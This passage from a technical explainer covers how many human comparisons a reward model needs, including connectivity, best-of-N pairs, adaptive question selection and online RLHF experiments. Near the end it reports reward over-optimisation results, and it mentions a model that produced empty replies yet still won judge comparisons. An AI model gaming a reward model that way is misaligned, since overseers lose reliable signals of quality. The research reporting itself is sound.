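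The researchers varied connectivity by changing how often low- and high-scoring replies appeared as the rejected option. Estimated connectivity peaked at 3.97 with a slight tilt towards low-scoring replies. It fell to 0.03 with an extreme tilt towards them and to 0.006 with an extreme tilt towards high-scoring ones. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low. The researchers call low-scoring rejected replies "easy negatives", but the chosen replies shifted with the rejected ones to keep the Bradley-Terry model exact. At the extremes, people would therefore mostly compare two bad replies or two good ones. The experiment doesn't test the common practice of pairing a good reply with an obviously bad one.

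High connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, because the true margins may be too small and because connectivity describes the two functions in the class that are hardest to tell apart, which may be unrelated to the true function. Choosing the rejected replies to maximise connectivity improved accuracy only when the margins were already large.

They then trained a linear reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets, using fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, SHP is based on Reddit votes, and UltraFeedback covers general requests. They tested all four reward models on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, with a larger reward model as the simulated annotator.

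| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that connectivity and margin size both matter. They attribute SHP's advantage over the two safety datasets to its connectivity, and UltraFeedback's advantage over SHP to its larger margins. Four datasets can't establish this. UltraFeedback had the advantage of being tested on its own kind of prompt, and PKU-SafeRLHF did no worse than HH-RLHF despite lower values on both measures.

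The measurements may also be unreliable. For this test, the researchers used a version of connectivity that equals 1 when training and test pairs come from the same distribution, yet they report 0.0009 for UltraFeedback and don't explain the difference. This may be partly because estimating a smallest eigenvalue over thousands of features from 10,000 pairs tends to give too low a value. The margins come from the fitted reward models because nobody can observe the true margins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 8.8 implies 99.98 per cent agreement, far above what these reward models achieved. A developer can therefore compute connectivity in advance but has no comparable way to check the margins.

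### Where the pairs come from

Developers of language models usually choose a procedure for generating replies rather than choosing pairs from a list, and this procedure determines both the margins and the connectivity. Sampling both replies from one model covers that model's range of outputs, but the two are often so similar that the margin is small.

Sampling from two models of different ability, or with different prompts, gives larger margins, but it never compares two replies from the same source. Shah and colleagues' results suggest that this pattern is acceptable in itself, since a graph that joins every item in one group to every item in the other has an error of the optimal order, as long as neither group has only a few items. But if two strong replies both beat the weak ones almost every time, the comparisons hardly show which of the two is better.

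A popular alternative is *best-of-N* sampling, where N is now the number of candidate replies. A model writes N replies to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the developer pairs it with a rejected reply, which is either a random one of the others (*best-versus-random*) or the worst (*best-versus-worst*). With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from such pairs. They start with a simplified case in which the rejected reply is an independent draw from the model. If F is the share of the model's replies that are no better than a given reply, and no single reply is common, the learned score is approximately

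(N − 1) × log F,

plus a constant for each prompt. This preserves the judge's ranking, and the margins grow in proportion to N − 1. For a reply at the 90th percentile and one at the 50th, the margin is 0.59 with N = 2 and 4.1 with N = 8. The scores depend only on percentiles among the model's own replies, so a large margin no longer means that people strongly prefer one reply.

The growth is uneven. With N = 8, the scores of replies at the 99th and 90th percentiles differ by only 0.67. If the rejected reply is instead the worst of a separate set of eight, they differ by almost 17, so the choice of rejected reply strongly affects how far the scores separate good replies from excellent ones. When both replies come from the same N candidates, as they do in practice, the better one always wins, so the Bradley-Terry scores have no finite optimum. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the developer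 limits the size of the scores, the fitted margins approach those of the simplified cases as N grows.

### The price of larger margins

Raising N also narrows the range of comparisons. Suppose a model can produce only four replies, all equally likely. With N = 2, best-versus-random sampling compares all six pairs equally often. As N grows, the best reply appears in nearly every pair, and the graph of comparisons changes from a complete graph to a star. Under best-versus-worst sampling, only the best-worst pair remains, and nothing connects the two middle replies to the rest.

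One term in Pukdee and colleagues' upper bounds does not shrink as N grows, so their theorems don't establish in general that the loss of connectivity is exponential in N, although they describe it that way. In the four-reply example, best-versus-worst connectivity falls exponentially towards zero, but best-versus-random connectivity falls only by half, from 2.67 to 1.33.

Large margins can make the fit harder. The complexity term has a factor that grows exponentially with the largest score the class allows, and the class must allow larger scores as N grows to contain the target. The accuracy bound treats this factor as fixed, so it understates how much harder the fit can become as N grows.

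In simulations with the same 16 artificial items, larger values of N gave higher accuracy when there were few training pairs. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 was at least as accurate as the larger values, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

The researchers found only half of this pattern with real text. They generated replies to UltraFeedback prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used a large reward model as the judge. A larger N again helped when there were few pairs, but with more pairs N = 2 matched the larger N and never beat it. In the best-versus-random test, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The larger dataset required generating fewer replies, 16,384 instead of 32,768.

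Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. This advice depends on what counts as a label. Finding the best of 16 replies takes 15 comparisons, because each of the other 15 replies has to lose at least once. Pukdee and colleagues say it takes at most about log₂N comparisons, or four for 16 replies, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. At 15 comparisons each, the 2,048 pairs would require 30,720 comparisons, against 8,192 for the dataset that performed equally well. A large N saves human effort only if a person can pick the best of many options at a glance, which is more plausible for images than for long replies.

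### Changing which replies the model generates

A developer can also enlarge the margin between two replies by generating more replies of intermediate quality, because the margin grows with the share of the model's output that falls between the two in quality. For safety, Pukdee and colleagues suggest generating many mediocre replies, which lie between harmful and acceptable ones.

They tested this with 512 best-versus-random pairs per dataset and N = 4, and varied how common replies from chosen quality bands were. On PKU-SafeRLHF, adding low-scoring replies improved accuracy the most, while adding high-scoring ones substantially reduced it. On school mathematics problems, where the model already produced mostly high-scoring solutions, adding more of them also reduced accuracy. A developer who filters out weak replies before collecting comparisons may therefore remove the ones that would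 teach the reward model to recognise bad answers.

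## Choosing each pair in light of earlier answers

A fixed set of pairs usually includes some questions whose answers can be inferred from earlier ones. If someone has accepted a large loss of brevity for a small gain in accuracy, there is no need to ask whether they would accept a smaller loss for the same gain. A learner that picks each pair after seeing the earlier answers can skip such questions. This greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed when people answer without error, but the reduction is much smaller when answers are noisy. For chatbots, two experiments from 2026 gave conflicting results on whether there is any reduction.

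### Halving the set of possible weights

For linear utilities and noise-free answers, Ge and colleagues give an algorithm that starts with every set of non-negative weights adding up to 1 and uses each answer to rule out part of that set. With two features, accuracy with weight p and brevity with weight 1 − p, this is the halving search from the earlier example. A pair with feature difference (1 − t, −t) tests whether p exceeds t, and the learner puts t in the middle of the remaining interval. If the true p is 0.7, the search starts like this:

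| Question | Feature difference, b minus a | Margin | Person picks | Remaining range of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.2 | b | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | (0.25, −0.75) | −0.05 | a | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | (0.375, −0.625) | 0.075 | b | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 4 | (0.3125, −0.6875) | 0.0125 | b | 0.6875 to 0.75 |

Seven pairs are enough to bring the estimated weights within a distance of 0.01 of the true ones. With random pairs whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the learner would need about 140. If one option won on every feature in every pair, no number of pairs would be enough.

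With three features, the possible weights form a triangle, and each corner stands for a person who cares about only one feature. Each question cuts the triangle along a straight line, and the answer shows which side of the line contains the true weights. The algorithm runs the halving search along two perpendicular axes in turn. This confines the true weights to a small square, and the algorithm outputs the square's centre. Reaching an error of 0.01 takes seven questions per axis, or 14 in total.

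For m features there are m − 1 axes. The search along each one continues until the remaining interval is at most 2ε/√(m − 1) long, so that no point in the resulting cube is more than ε from its centre. The total number of questions is of order

m log(√m/ε).

With 50 features and an error of 0.01, 441 questions are enough. Halving the error to 0.005 adds only one question per axis, or 49 in total, whereas a learner using random pairs would need about twice as many questions as before. The proof also holds if the pairs are slightly off target, as long as each answer still removes at least two fifths of the interval.

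The printed algorithm needs a small repair. It fixes one option and adds the feature difference to get the other. If the fixed option scores zero on every feature, the other would need a negative score wherever the difference is negative, which the model doesn't allow. The learner can instead assign the positive entries of the difference to one option and the negative entries, with their signs flipped, to the other. For a difference of (0.5, −0.5), one option scores (0.5, 0) and the other (0, 0.5).

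### The fewest questions that could be enough

No method can do much better than this when errors are small. Zilberstein and colleagues prove it by counting:

1. Choose a collection of possible weightings in which any two are more than 2ε apart. For m features, the collection can contain at least c(1/ε)^(m − 1) weightings, where c doesn't depend on ε.
2. Each question has at most three answers (a, b or equal), so Q questions can produce at most 3^Q different sequences of answers.
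3. If there are fewer sequences than weightings, two of the weightings produce the same sequence, and the learner returns the same estimate for both.
4. That estimate is more than ε away from at least one of them.

So Q must be at least of order m log(1/ε), which differs from the upper bound only by the √m inside the logarithm. The constant c shrinks quickly as features are added, so this lower bound is informative only when ε is small compared with 1/√m. For 50 features, an error of 0.01 and yes-or-no answers, the volume of the set of weights implies a minimum of about 112 questions. That is roughly a quarter of the 441 that Ge and colleagues' algorithm may use.

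Adaptive questions don't make every class of utility functions learnable. Zilberstein and colleagues also consider two people whose utilities can be any functions that never fall when an outcome improves. Finding an outcome with the highest total utility can then require a number of answers that grows exponentially with the number of features, no matter how the learner chooses its questions.

### Repeating questions when answers are noisy

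A single wrong answer can ruin the halving search, because the learner permanently discards the half that contains the true weights. In Ge and colleagues' noisy version, the learner therefore asks each question T times and follows the majority answer. If the vote is too close to even, the true weights must lie near the current cut, so the learner accepts the cut as its estimate and moves on to the next axis.

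The required T depends on p₀ = F(ε/√(m − 1)), the probability of a correct answer at the smallest margin the learner has to resolve. Theorem 10 states a total of order

log(1/δ)/(p₀ − 1/2)²,

but its proof multiplies this by the number of different questions, m log(√m/ε), and the theorem leaves that factor out.

With two features, Bradley-Terry answers, an error of 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, the search has at most four different questions, but the proof requires about 112,000 repetitions of each, or up to 450,000 answers. If the weights are near (0.5, 0.5), estimating them from the vote share on a single pair with difference (1, −1) would take about 3,100 answers for the same accuracy. The majority method discards the vote share, but it requires knowing only p₀, not the whole answer curve. It also repeats the easy early questions as often as the hard late ones, which a practical version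 could avoid.

Adaptive selection compares no better with fixed pairs when there are more features. For Bradley-Terry answers, the number of comparisons in its guarantee grows roughly as m²/ε², while maximum likelihood needs on the order of m/ε² fixed pairs, provided they vary well in every direction. Under this answer model, each answer gives only limited information about a margin, so no way of choosing pairs can reduce the number of comparisons below the order of 1/ε². Noise therefore removes the exponential advantage of adaptive questions, leaving only the benefit of avoiding pairs that would teach the learner little.

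Zilberstein and colleagues compared several methods in simulation before their heart transplant study, using six features and 20 random sets of true weights. Choosing pairs at random didn't reach the target accuracy within 250 questions. Ge and colleagues' noise-free search was among the fastest methods, and Zilberstein and colleagues' new method needed nearly the same number of questions. When the simulated answers were noisy, the search lost the most accuracy, and the new method had 30 per cent less error. The budget of 250 questions was too small for the repetitions that the theory requires.

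The new method is more robust partly because it tolerates small contradictions. In its first phase, each question cuts through a central point of the remaining weightings, and the learner keeps weightings that contradict an answer by only a small amount. After 30 questions, the second phase works with a finite list of candidates. The learner has the person rank a small random sample through pairwise questions, then eliminates every candidate that the ranking rules out as the best. The proven upper bound on the expected number of questions is of order m² log²(1/ε), times a smaller logarithmic factor. This is worse than the bound for the halving search, but it made little difference in the simulations.

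### Constructing the pair

These results assume that the learner can construct a pair with any feature difference. The heart study nearly met this assumption, because each option was a column of six figures and Zilberstein and colleagues allowed combinations that no current allocation policy could achieve. A film recommender can offer only existing films. For a chatbot, the learner would need to write two replies whose 2,048 or more network features differ by specified amounts.

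Ge and colleagues assume that one can find an option whose features match given values as closely as desired. They suggest numerical methods for this search but don't count its computing time. They acknowledge the common objection that artificially generated questions may make no sense to the people who answer them, and reply that researchers have generated useful artificial examples for text classification.

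The size of the saving depends on this assumption. Ge and colleagues note that active learning needs exponentially fewer labels than passive learning for simple thresholds, but in general offers no such improvement for halfspaces, the class that linear utilities produce. Their algorithm avoids this limit because it constructs its questions instead of choosing among existing ones. Language-model developers have less control over their questions. They can generate 16 replies to a prompt and choose among the 120 possible pairs, but those pairs may not include one close to the ideal question.

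### Asking where plausible utilities disagree

A learner can also handle noise by lowering the probability of weights that conflict with an answer, without discarding them. It then picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty most. Sadigh and colleagues (2017) and Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), both cited by Zilberstein and colleagues as related work, developed such methods for robots. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the weights, considers pairs of possible robot movements, and estimates how much of the distribution each answer would rule out.

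Suppose the accuracy weight is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. The next comparison can use a pair with difference (1, −1) or one with difference (0.4, 0.6).

| Feature difference | P(b) if p = 0.2 | P(b) if p = 0.5 | P(b) if p = 0.8 | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 35.4% | 50% | 64.6% | 0.041 bits |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 63.6% | 62.2% | 60.8% | 0.0004 bits |

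The first question yields about a hundred times as much information as the second, because the three weights predict different answers to it. If the person picks b, the probability of p = 0.8 rises from 33 to 43 per cent. The first question still yields only 0.04 bits, because the answer is noisy and the margins are small.

A good selection rule has to choose pairs for which the plausible utilities make different predictions, because an answer can be hard to predict without being informative. If both options are identical, for example, every set of weights predicts that the person picks each with probability one half, so the answer reveals nothing about the weights. A rule that selects only for uncertain answers will waste questions on pairs whose answers are pure noise.

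### Spending answers on near-ties

Developers often have a large pool of unlabelled pairs and can afford to label only some of them. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose labelling the pairs whose better option is still in doubt. After each batch of answers, their learner computes an estimated margin and an error range for every pair, and picks the pair with the largest

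width of the error range − |estimated margin|,

where the width is measured from the estimate to one end of the range.

Suppose one pair has an estimated margin of 3, give or take 2, and another has 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but the margin is almost certainly positive. The first pair's score is 2 − 3 = −1 and the second's is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the learner asks about the second. Many earlier methods use only the width of the range and would choose the first.

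Zhao and Jun show how large the gain can be with an example of d pairs that share no features. Every margin is 1 except one, which is ε. A method that considers only the widths spreads its questions almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² answers to rank every pair correctly. Their method needs on the order of d + 1/ε², because it stops asking about a pair once the better option is clear. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the two methods need 10,000 and 200 answers, ignoring constants and logarithms. The gain would be smaller if the pairs shared features, since an answer about one pair would then help with others.

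They also analyse a more elaborate method that recomputes the ideal mix of questions in each round. When margins are limited, the main term in the number of answers it needs is close to the lowest possible. But it has to repeat all its questions at the end and fit the final model to the new answers, because the usual error bounds assume that the choice of pairs didn't depend on the answers, which is false for adaptively collected data.

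Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons of chatbot replies, adding 50 labels at a time to a linear reward model with fixed features from the small language model Gemma 2. Over 50 runs, the model predicted held-out choices more accurately when their rule selected the training pairs than when the pairs were selected at random or by four other active methods. They also used the reward models to pick the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts, and had two larger reward models score the picks. The picks made using their rule did better than those made using any alternative, although some differences were within the margin of error.

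People had labeled each pair once in advance, so the test shows that some existing human comparisons are more useful than others for training a linear reward model. Collecting answers on near-ties is less worthwhile if the developer cares about lost utility. In the example with 100 pairs, about half the answers go to a single pair on which a mistake would lose only 0.1 in utility. Zhao and Jun defend their target by arguing that a reward model should rank all the replies, not only identify the best.

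### Comparing replies with a weak opponent

In *online* training, the current policy generates replies, an annotator compares them, and the developer updates the policy before generating the next batch. The pairs therefore depend on earlier answers, even if nobody selects the pairs. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that online training can fail badly when the second reply in each pair comes from a much weaker policy, such as the one training started from.

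Suppose the starting policy's reply to a prompt has a reward of 0, the current policy's reply has 8, and the best possible reply has 9. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the current reply would beat the starting reply 99.966 per cent of the time, and the best reply would do so 99.988 per cent. An experimenter would need about 52,000 answers to tell these two rates apart with a 5 per cent chance of error either way. The current and best replies differ in reward by 1, so an experimenter who compares them directly needs only 11 answers to identify the better one with 95 per cent confidence.

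Because the answer curve flattens quickly at large margins, the earlier guarantees for online training contain a factor that grows exponentially with R_max, the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. Researchers had suspected that this exponential factor was unavoidable. It matters in practice for questions with one correct answer, where a right reply beats a wrong one almost every time.

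Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by making the opponent stronger as training proceeds. Their method, SE-POPO, works in stages:

1. The opponent in the first stage is the starting policy.
2. The policy trains against this opponent, with a bonus for trying replies that might beat it more often.
3. If the opponent is far below the best policy, the trained policy ends the stage at least a constant amount of reward above it.
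4. The trained policy becomes the opponent for the next stage.

After about R_max stages, the opponent is close enough to the best policy for comparisons to be informative. The key lemma states that when a reply is at most 1 above its opponent in reward, the reward it loses compared with the best reply is at most 20R_max times the win probability it loses. The number of comparisons is then of order

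d·R_max⁷/ε²,

up to logarithms, where d is the number of features and ε is the tolerated loss of reward.

This settles the theoretical question, but the seventh power grows quickly. For a reward range of 10, R_max⁷ is ten million, while e¹⁰ is about 22,000. The polynomial becomes smaller than e^R_max only above a range of about 21. That crossing point is only a rough guide, because the older bounds may have larger exponents and both kinds of bound describe the worst case.

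SE-POPO's gain over existing methods was small in the experiments. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using a reward model as the annotator. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO won 73.3 per cent of comparisons, against 73.0 for an earlier exploration method and 72.4 for online training without deliberate exploration. They had simplified SE-POPO to save computing time, and the model trained with it gave slightly longer replies.

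A separate test supports the point about opponents more clearly. When both replies came from the current policy, the average reward rose from −3.35 after the second round to −0.02 after the third. When one reply came from the starting policy, it rose only from −4.09 to −2.63. The published table swaps the two third-round figures, which contradicts the text and the main results. The win rates after the third round, 91.2 and 89.4 per cent, barely reflect the difference because both policies already beat their opponent most of the time.

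### Matching 200,000 answers with 20,000

The largest reported saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). A Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other tasks, with one comparison per prompt. The simulated annotator was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. It computed Bradley-Terry probabilities from its scores and drew each answer at random according to those probabilities. The team then measured how often the annotator preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts.

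They compared four ways of collecting the answers:

- *Offline*: the starting model writes all the replies, and the team fits the reward model and then trains the policy.
- *Periodic*: the team repeats the offline procedure after every 25,600 answers, with new replies from the latest policy.
- *Online*: the team updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 answers. For each prompt, the current policy writes 16 replies, and the annotator compares two of them chosen at random.
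- *Information-directed*: as in the online method, but the learner chooses which two of the 16 replies to compare.

The learner adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which estimates the probability that one reply beats another. It picks the pair on which these estimates vary most. In one example, the prompt asks whether a remark about water in food is positive or negative. The learner skips the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and selects "positive" and "Neutral." The extra networks increase the number of parameters by less than 5 per cent.

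The information-directed method used fewer than 20,000 answers to match the win rate that the offline method reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues expect the gain to grow to a thousandfold at a million answers.

Earlier versions of online updating improved for a while and then collapsed. The team prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, which makes the policy slightly more likely to repeat the replies it is trained on.

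### No consistent gain over random pairs

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters using online *direct preference optimisation*, which updates the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The method estimates a reply's reward from the change in its probability since the start of training. They compared two ways of choosing which pairs of replies to label, both using replies written by the current policy. One chose pairs at random. The other first chose the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain what to write, and then the pairs with the largest estimated difference in reward.

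Their tables cover 27 combinations of model, task and simulated judge, and the results are usually averaged over three runs. Random pairs gave a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the combinations, including all six in which a version of GPT-5 was the judge. Each cycle of collecting answers and updating the policy took 180.9 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long as the 8.95 seconds with random pairs.

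Active selection sometimes seemed to prevent a large drop in accuracy. When a small Gemma model was trained for harmlessness with a safety-focused reward model as judge, random pairs lowered its accuracy on general tests by 9.6 points on average, with large differences between runs, while active selection left its accuracy unchanged. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may stabilise fragile models. But in their results for general instructions, a Llama model lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random pairs.

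They also show how misleading a win rate can be. In one run, the Gemma model gradually stopped answering, until all 16 sampled replies were empty. The judge still preferred its output to the starting model's more than 70 per cent of the time.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
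|---|---|---|
| Trained models | One, 9 billion parameters | Four, 1.7 to 7 billion parameters |
| Prompts | 200,000 on many kinds of task | 10,000 per task, for harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions |
| Baseline | Offline, replies from the starting model | Online, random pairs from the current model |
| Selection rule | Most disagreement among 100 reward estimates | Most uncertain prompts, then largest estimated margins |
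| Simulated annotator | Reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Three reward models and three versions of GPT-5 |
| Main result | 20,000 answers match 200,000 | Random pairs ahead in 17 of 27 cases |

The baselines matter most when comparing these results. Asghari and colleagues' tenfold figure comes from comparing their full method with an offline one, which neither updates the policy during collection nor chooses its pairs. Oh and colleagues' baseline already updates online, so their test isolates the effect of selection. The corresponding comparison in Asghari and colleagues' study is between the information-directed and online methods. They plot both curves and report that every other method did much better than the offline one, and that the information-directed method did best. But they give a figure only for the combined gain, so the tenfold saving can't be credited to the choice of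 pairs alone.

They put the savings from active selection in earlier work at two to five times. If choosing pairs saved as much here, online updating would account for the remaining factor of two to five. This is only an illustration, since the earlier studies used different baselines and narrower sets of prompts. Some of the gain from online updating may also come from better use of the reward model, rather than from fresh replies. To update the policy, the online method uses the replies that the reward model scores highest and lowest among the 16, and it trains on additional prompts that no annotator sees.

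*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same team, gives cleaner evidence that choosing pairs can help. The team trained only the reward model, which then picked the best of 100 replies to each new prompt. The language model stayed fixed, so online policy updates can't explain the results. Actively selecting pairs reached high win rates with far fewer simulated answers than sampling pairs directly from the language model.

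The best rule in that study was *double Thompson sampling*. The learner keeps several reward estimates, draws two at random, and compares the reply that scores highest under one with the reply that scores highest under the other, so it asks mostly about replies that might be the best. This worked better than picking the pair on which the estimates disagree most, which can waste answers on replies already known to be poor. Asghari and colleagues still used the disagreement rule in 2026. The waste may matter less when the policy improves during collection, because an improving policy produces fewer poor replies.

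Oh and colleagues tested a very different rule, which prioritizes pairs with large estimated margins. If the estimates are right, these are the least informative pairs under the Bradley-Terry model. A surprising answer would teach the learner a lot, but such answers should be rare. Their result is good evidence against this rule on small models, and they acknowledge that other rules might do better. It is weak evidence against rules that select pairs based on disagreement or select contenders for the best reply.

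The additional 172 seconds per cycle that they report are time on a graphics processor. There is little reason to spend that time if a reward model supplies the labels at almost no cost. But when lawyers supply them at about $16 per comparison, the selection could pay for itself by saving a few answers per cycle, if it saves any.

For a developer, fresh replies from the current policy are the safer choice, and any selection rule should have to beat random pairs of those replies. Neither 2026 study establishes how many human answers a rule would save, because simulated annotators have one fixed utility function and don't get tired. In the Google DeepMind study, their answers also follow exactly the Bradley-Terry model that the learner assumes. A rule that selects for disagreement may send people the pairs whose differences are hardest to see, and their answers would then be noisiest on the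 questions chosen as informative.

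## Judging how many comparisons are enough

The methods described so far give budgets ranging from 45 to almost 18 million comparisons for the same small problem. Working through the calculations shows which assumptions cause this spread. Nobody can do these calculations for a large neural reward model, so its developers rely on measured curves and on checks they make as they collect the data.

### One budget worked in full

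Suppose utility is a weighted sum of ten features, each spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The developer wants the learned weights within a distance of 0.1 of the true ones. If every set of weights is equally likely, a guess of equal weights, made without any comparisons, will typically be off by about 0.29.

If the person answering never makes a mistake, the halving search of Ge and colleagues takes 45 questions for ten features. It has nine directions to search and must narrow each to an interval of length 2 × 0.1/√9, or about 0.067. At the start, no direction is longer than √2, or about 1.41, which is the distance between two people who each care about a single, different feature. Four halvings reduce this to 0.088 and a fifth to 0.044, so each of the nine directions takes five questions.

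Now let the person answer by the Bradley-Terry model and let the pairs be random:

1. The difference between two random options on one feature has variance 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6.
2. Margins are typically about 0.17, so every answer is close to a coin toss and carries about 1/4 of a unit of information about the margin.
3. Each answer therefore adds about 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24 to the information about each weight, and after n answers the variance of each estimated weight is about 24/n.
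4. Over ten weights the squared error averages 240/n, which equals 0.1² when n is 24,000.

That number gives a typical error of 0.1. To be 95 per cent sure that the error stays within 0.1, the developer needs about 44,000 comparisons.

The third budget comes from the noisy version of the halving search, which repeats each of the 45 questions and follows the majority. The smallest margin it has to resolve is 0.1/√9, or 0.033, at which a Bradley-Terry person picks the better option with probability 0.5083. If all 45 majorities are to be right with probability 0.95, each may fail with probability 0.00114 at most. The proof then requires

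4/0.00833² × ln(1/0.00114) ≈ 390,000

votes on each question, or 17.6 million in total. The usual form of the inequality in the proof has a better constant, which would roughly halve this.

| Pairs and answers | What the number promises | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed pairs, no noise | Error of at most 0.1 | 45 |
| Random pairs, Bradley-Terry answers | Typical error of 0.1 | 24,000 |
| Random pairs, Bradley-Terry answers | Error of at most 0.1, 95% of the time | 44,000 |
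| Constructed pairs, majority votes | Error of at most 0.1, at least 95% of the time | 17.6 million |

### Why the budgets differ

Noise accounts for most of the increase from 45 to 24,000 comparisons. The person in this example picks the better of two random options only about 53 per cent of the time. If all utilities were ten times as large and the noise stayed the same, roughly 400 random pairs would be enough. A developer who doesn't know how noisy the answers will be can therefore misjudge the number of comparisons needed by a factor of 60. It makes sense to measure the noise first by repeating some questions in a small pilot.

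Choosing better pairs also reduces the number of answers needed, though by less. Suppose one option in each pair scores 1 on a feature and the other scores 0, with a separate coin toss for each feature deciding which. The squared difference on each feature is then 1 instead of 1/6, and 4,000 to 5,100 answers are enough, depending on the weights.

The increase from 24,000 to 17.6 million comes from majority voting, not from the person. After 390,000 votes on one pair, the vote share determines the margin with a standard error of about 0.003, roughly a tenth of the 0.033 the search must resolve. Majority voting ignores the vote share and keeps only the winner. A learner that used the vote share would need one pair per direction and 3,600 votes on each, or 32,400 in total. The guarantee requires five questions per direction instead of one, and about 108 times as many votes on each, because all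 45 majorities must be right even if every pair is as close as the search can resolve. Most pairs are further apart than that, and at a margin of 0.3 the same formula requires about 4,900 votes.

The large-sample formula is the most useful of these for planning, provided that the answer model is roughly right. A developer can check the formula by choosing some weights, simulating answers from them, and measuring how far the fitted weights are from the chosen ones. The guarantee is less useful for planning, but it proves that a finite number of comparisons is enough.

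### How reward models fail under pressure

A neural reward model has no short list of weights to recover, so it should be judged by the policy that results from it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this using a 6-billion-parameter reward model as a simulated annotator. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of its noise-free comparisons. They then optimised against each small model, by reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling, and tracked how the annotator scored the results.

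The small model's score kept rising, while the annotator's score rose and then fell. This is *over-optimisation*: training or selecting so hard on a reward model that the true utility stalls or drops. Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original policy. The gain in true utility closely followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

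Here α describes how quickly utility rises at first and β how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) with a gain of α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain there. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data with N up to 1,000, then confirmed that it also held for N up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. With more, they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times didn't help. They found no clean formula linking α and β to the number of comparisons.

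Methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods' win rates.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward rose steadily throughout, but scores on mathematics and programming tests improved quickly and then levelled off. They also found that, for the same number of labelled solutions, training the reward model on more mathematics questions worked better than using more solutions per question. The solutions were labelled only as right or wrong, so this finding may not carry over exactly to human comparisons.

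### Gains that grow with the logarithm of the data

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons.

They derive it from a simplified model. There is a large stock of possible replies, whose utilities are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each reply is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The learner sees M comparisons, on pairs chosen without any knowledge of the utilities, and then has to return a relevant reply to a new prompt. Two things limit how far its choice can exceed the average:

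1. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM are relevant to the new prompt. The learner knows nothing about any other reply, so it can do no better than pick the best of these. The best of N draws from a bell curve lies on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.
2. A policy whose divergence from the original is at most K can raise average utility by at most σ√(2K). Best-of-N sampling shows why the limit has the same form, since its divergence is about log N − 1. A budget of K thus buys a choice among roughly e^K replies.

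Together these give an upper limit of

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues show that a learner can come close to the limit by taking about √(2M) replies and comparing every pair once. This uses at most M comparisons and reveals the complete ranking, from which the learner returns the best relevant reply. For large M, the same formula holds with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). The logarithm of √M is half that of M, so the two limits differ by a factor of at most about √2. If answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, the learner ranks the replies by their share of wins, and the resulting loss vanishes as M grows.

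With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the gain from the data is at most 4.17σ. Doubling the comparisons raises this limit by 4 per cent, to 4.33σ.

### Testing the logarithmic law

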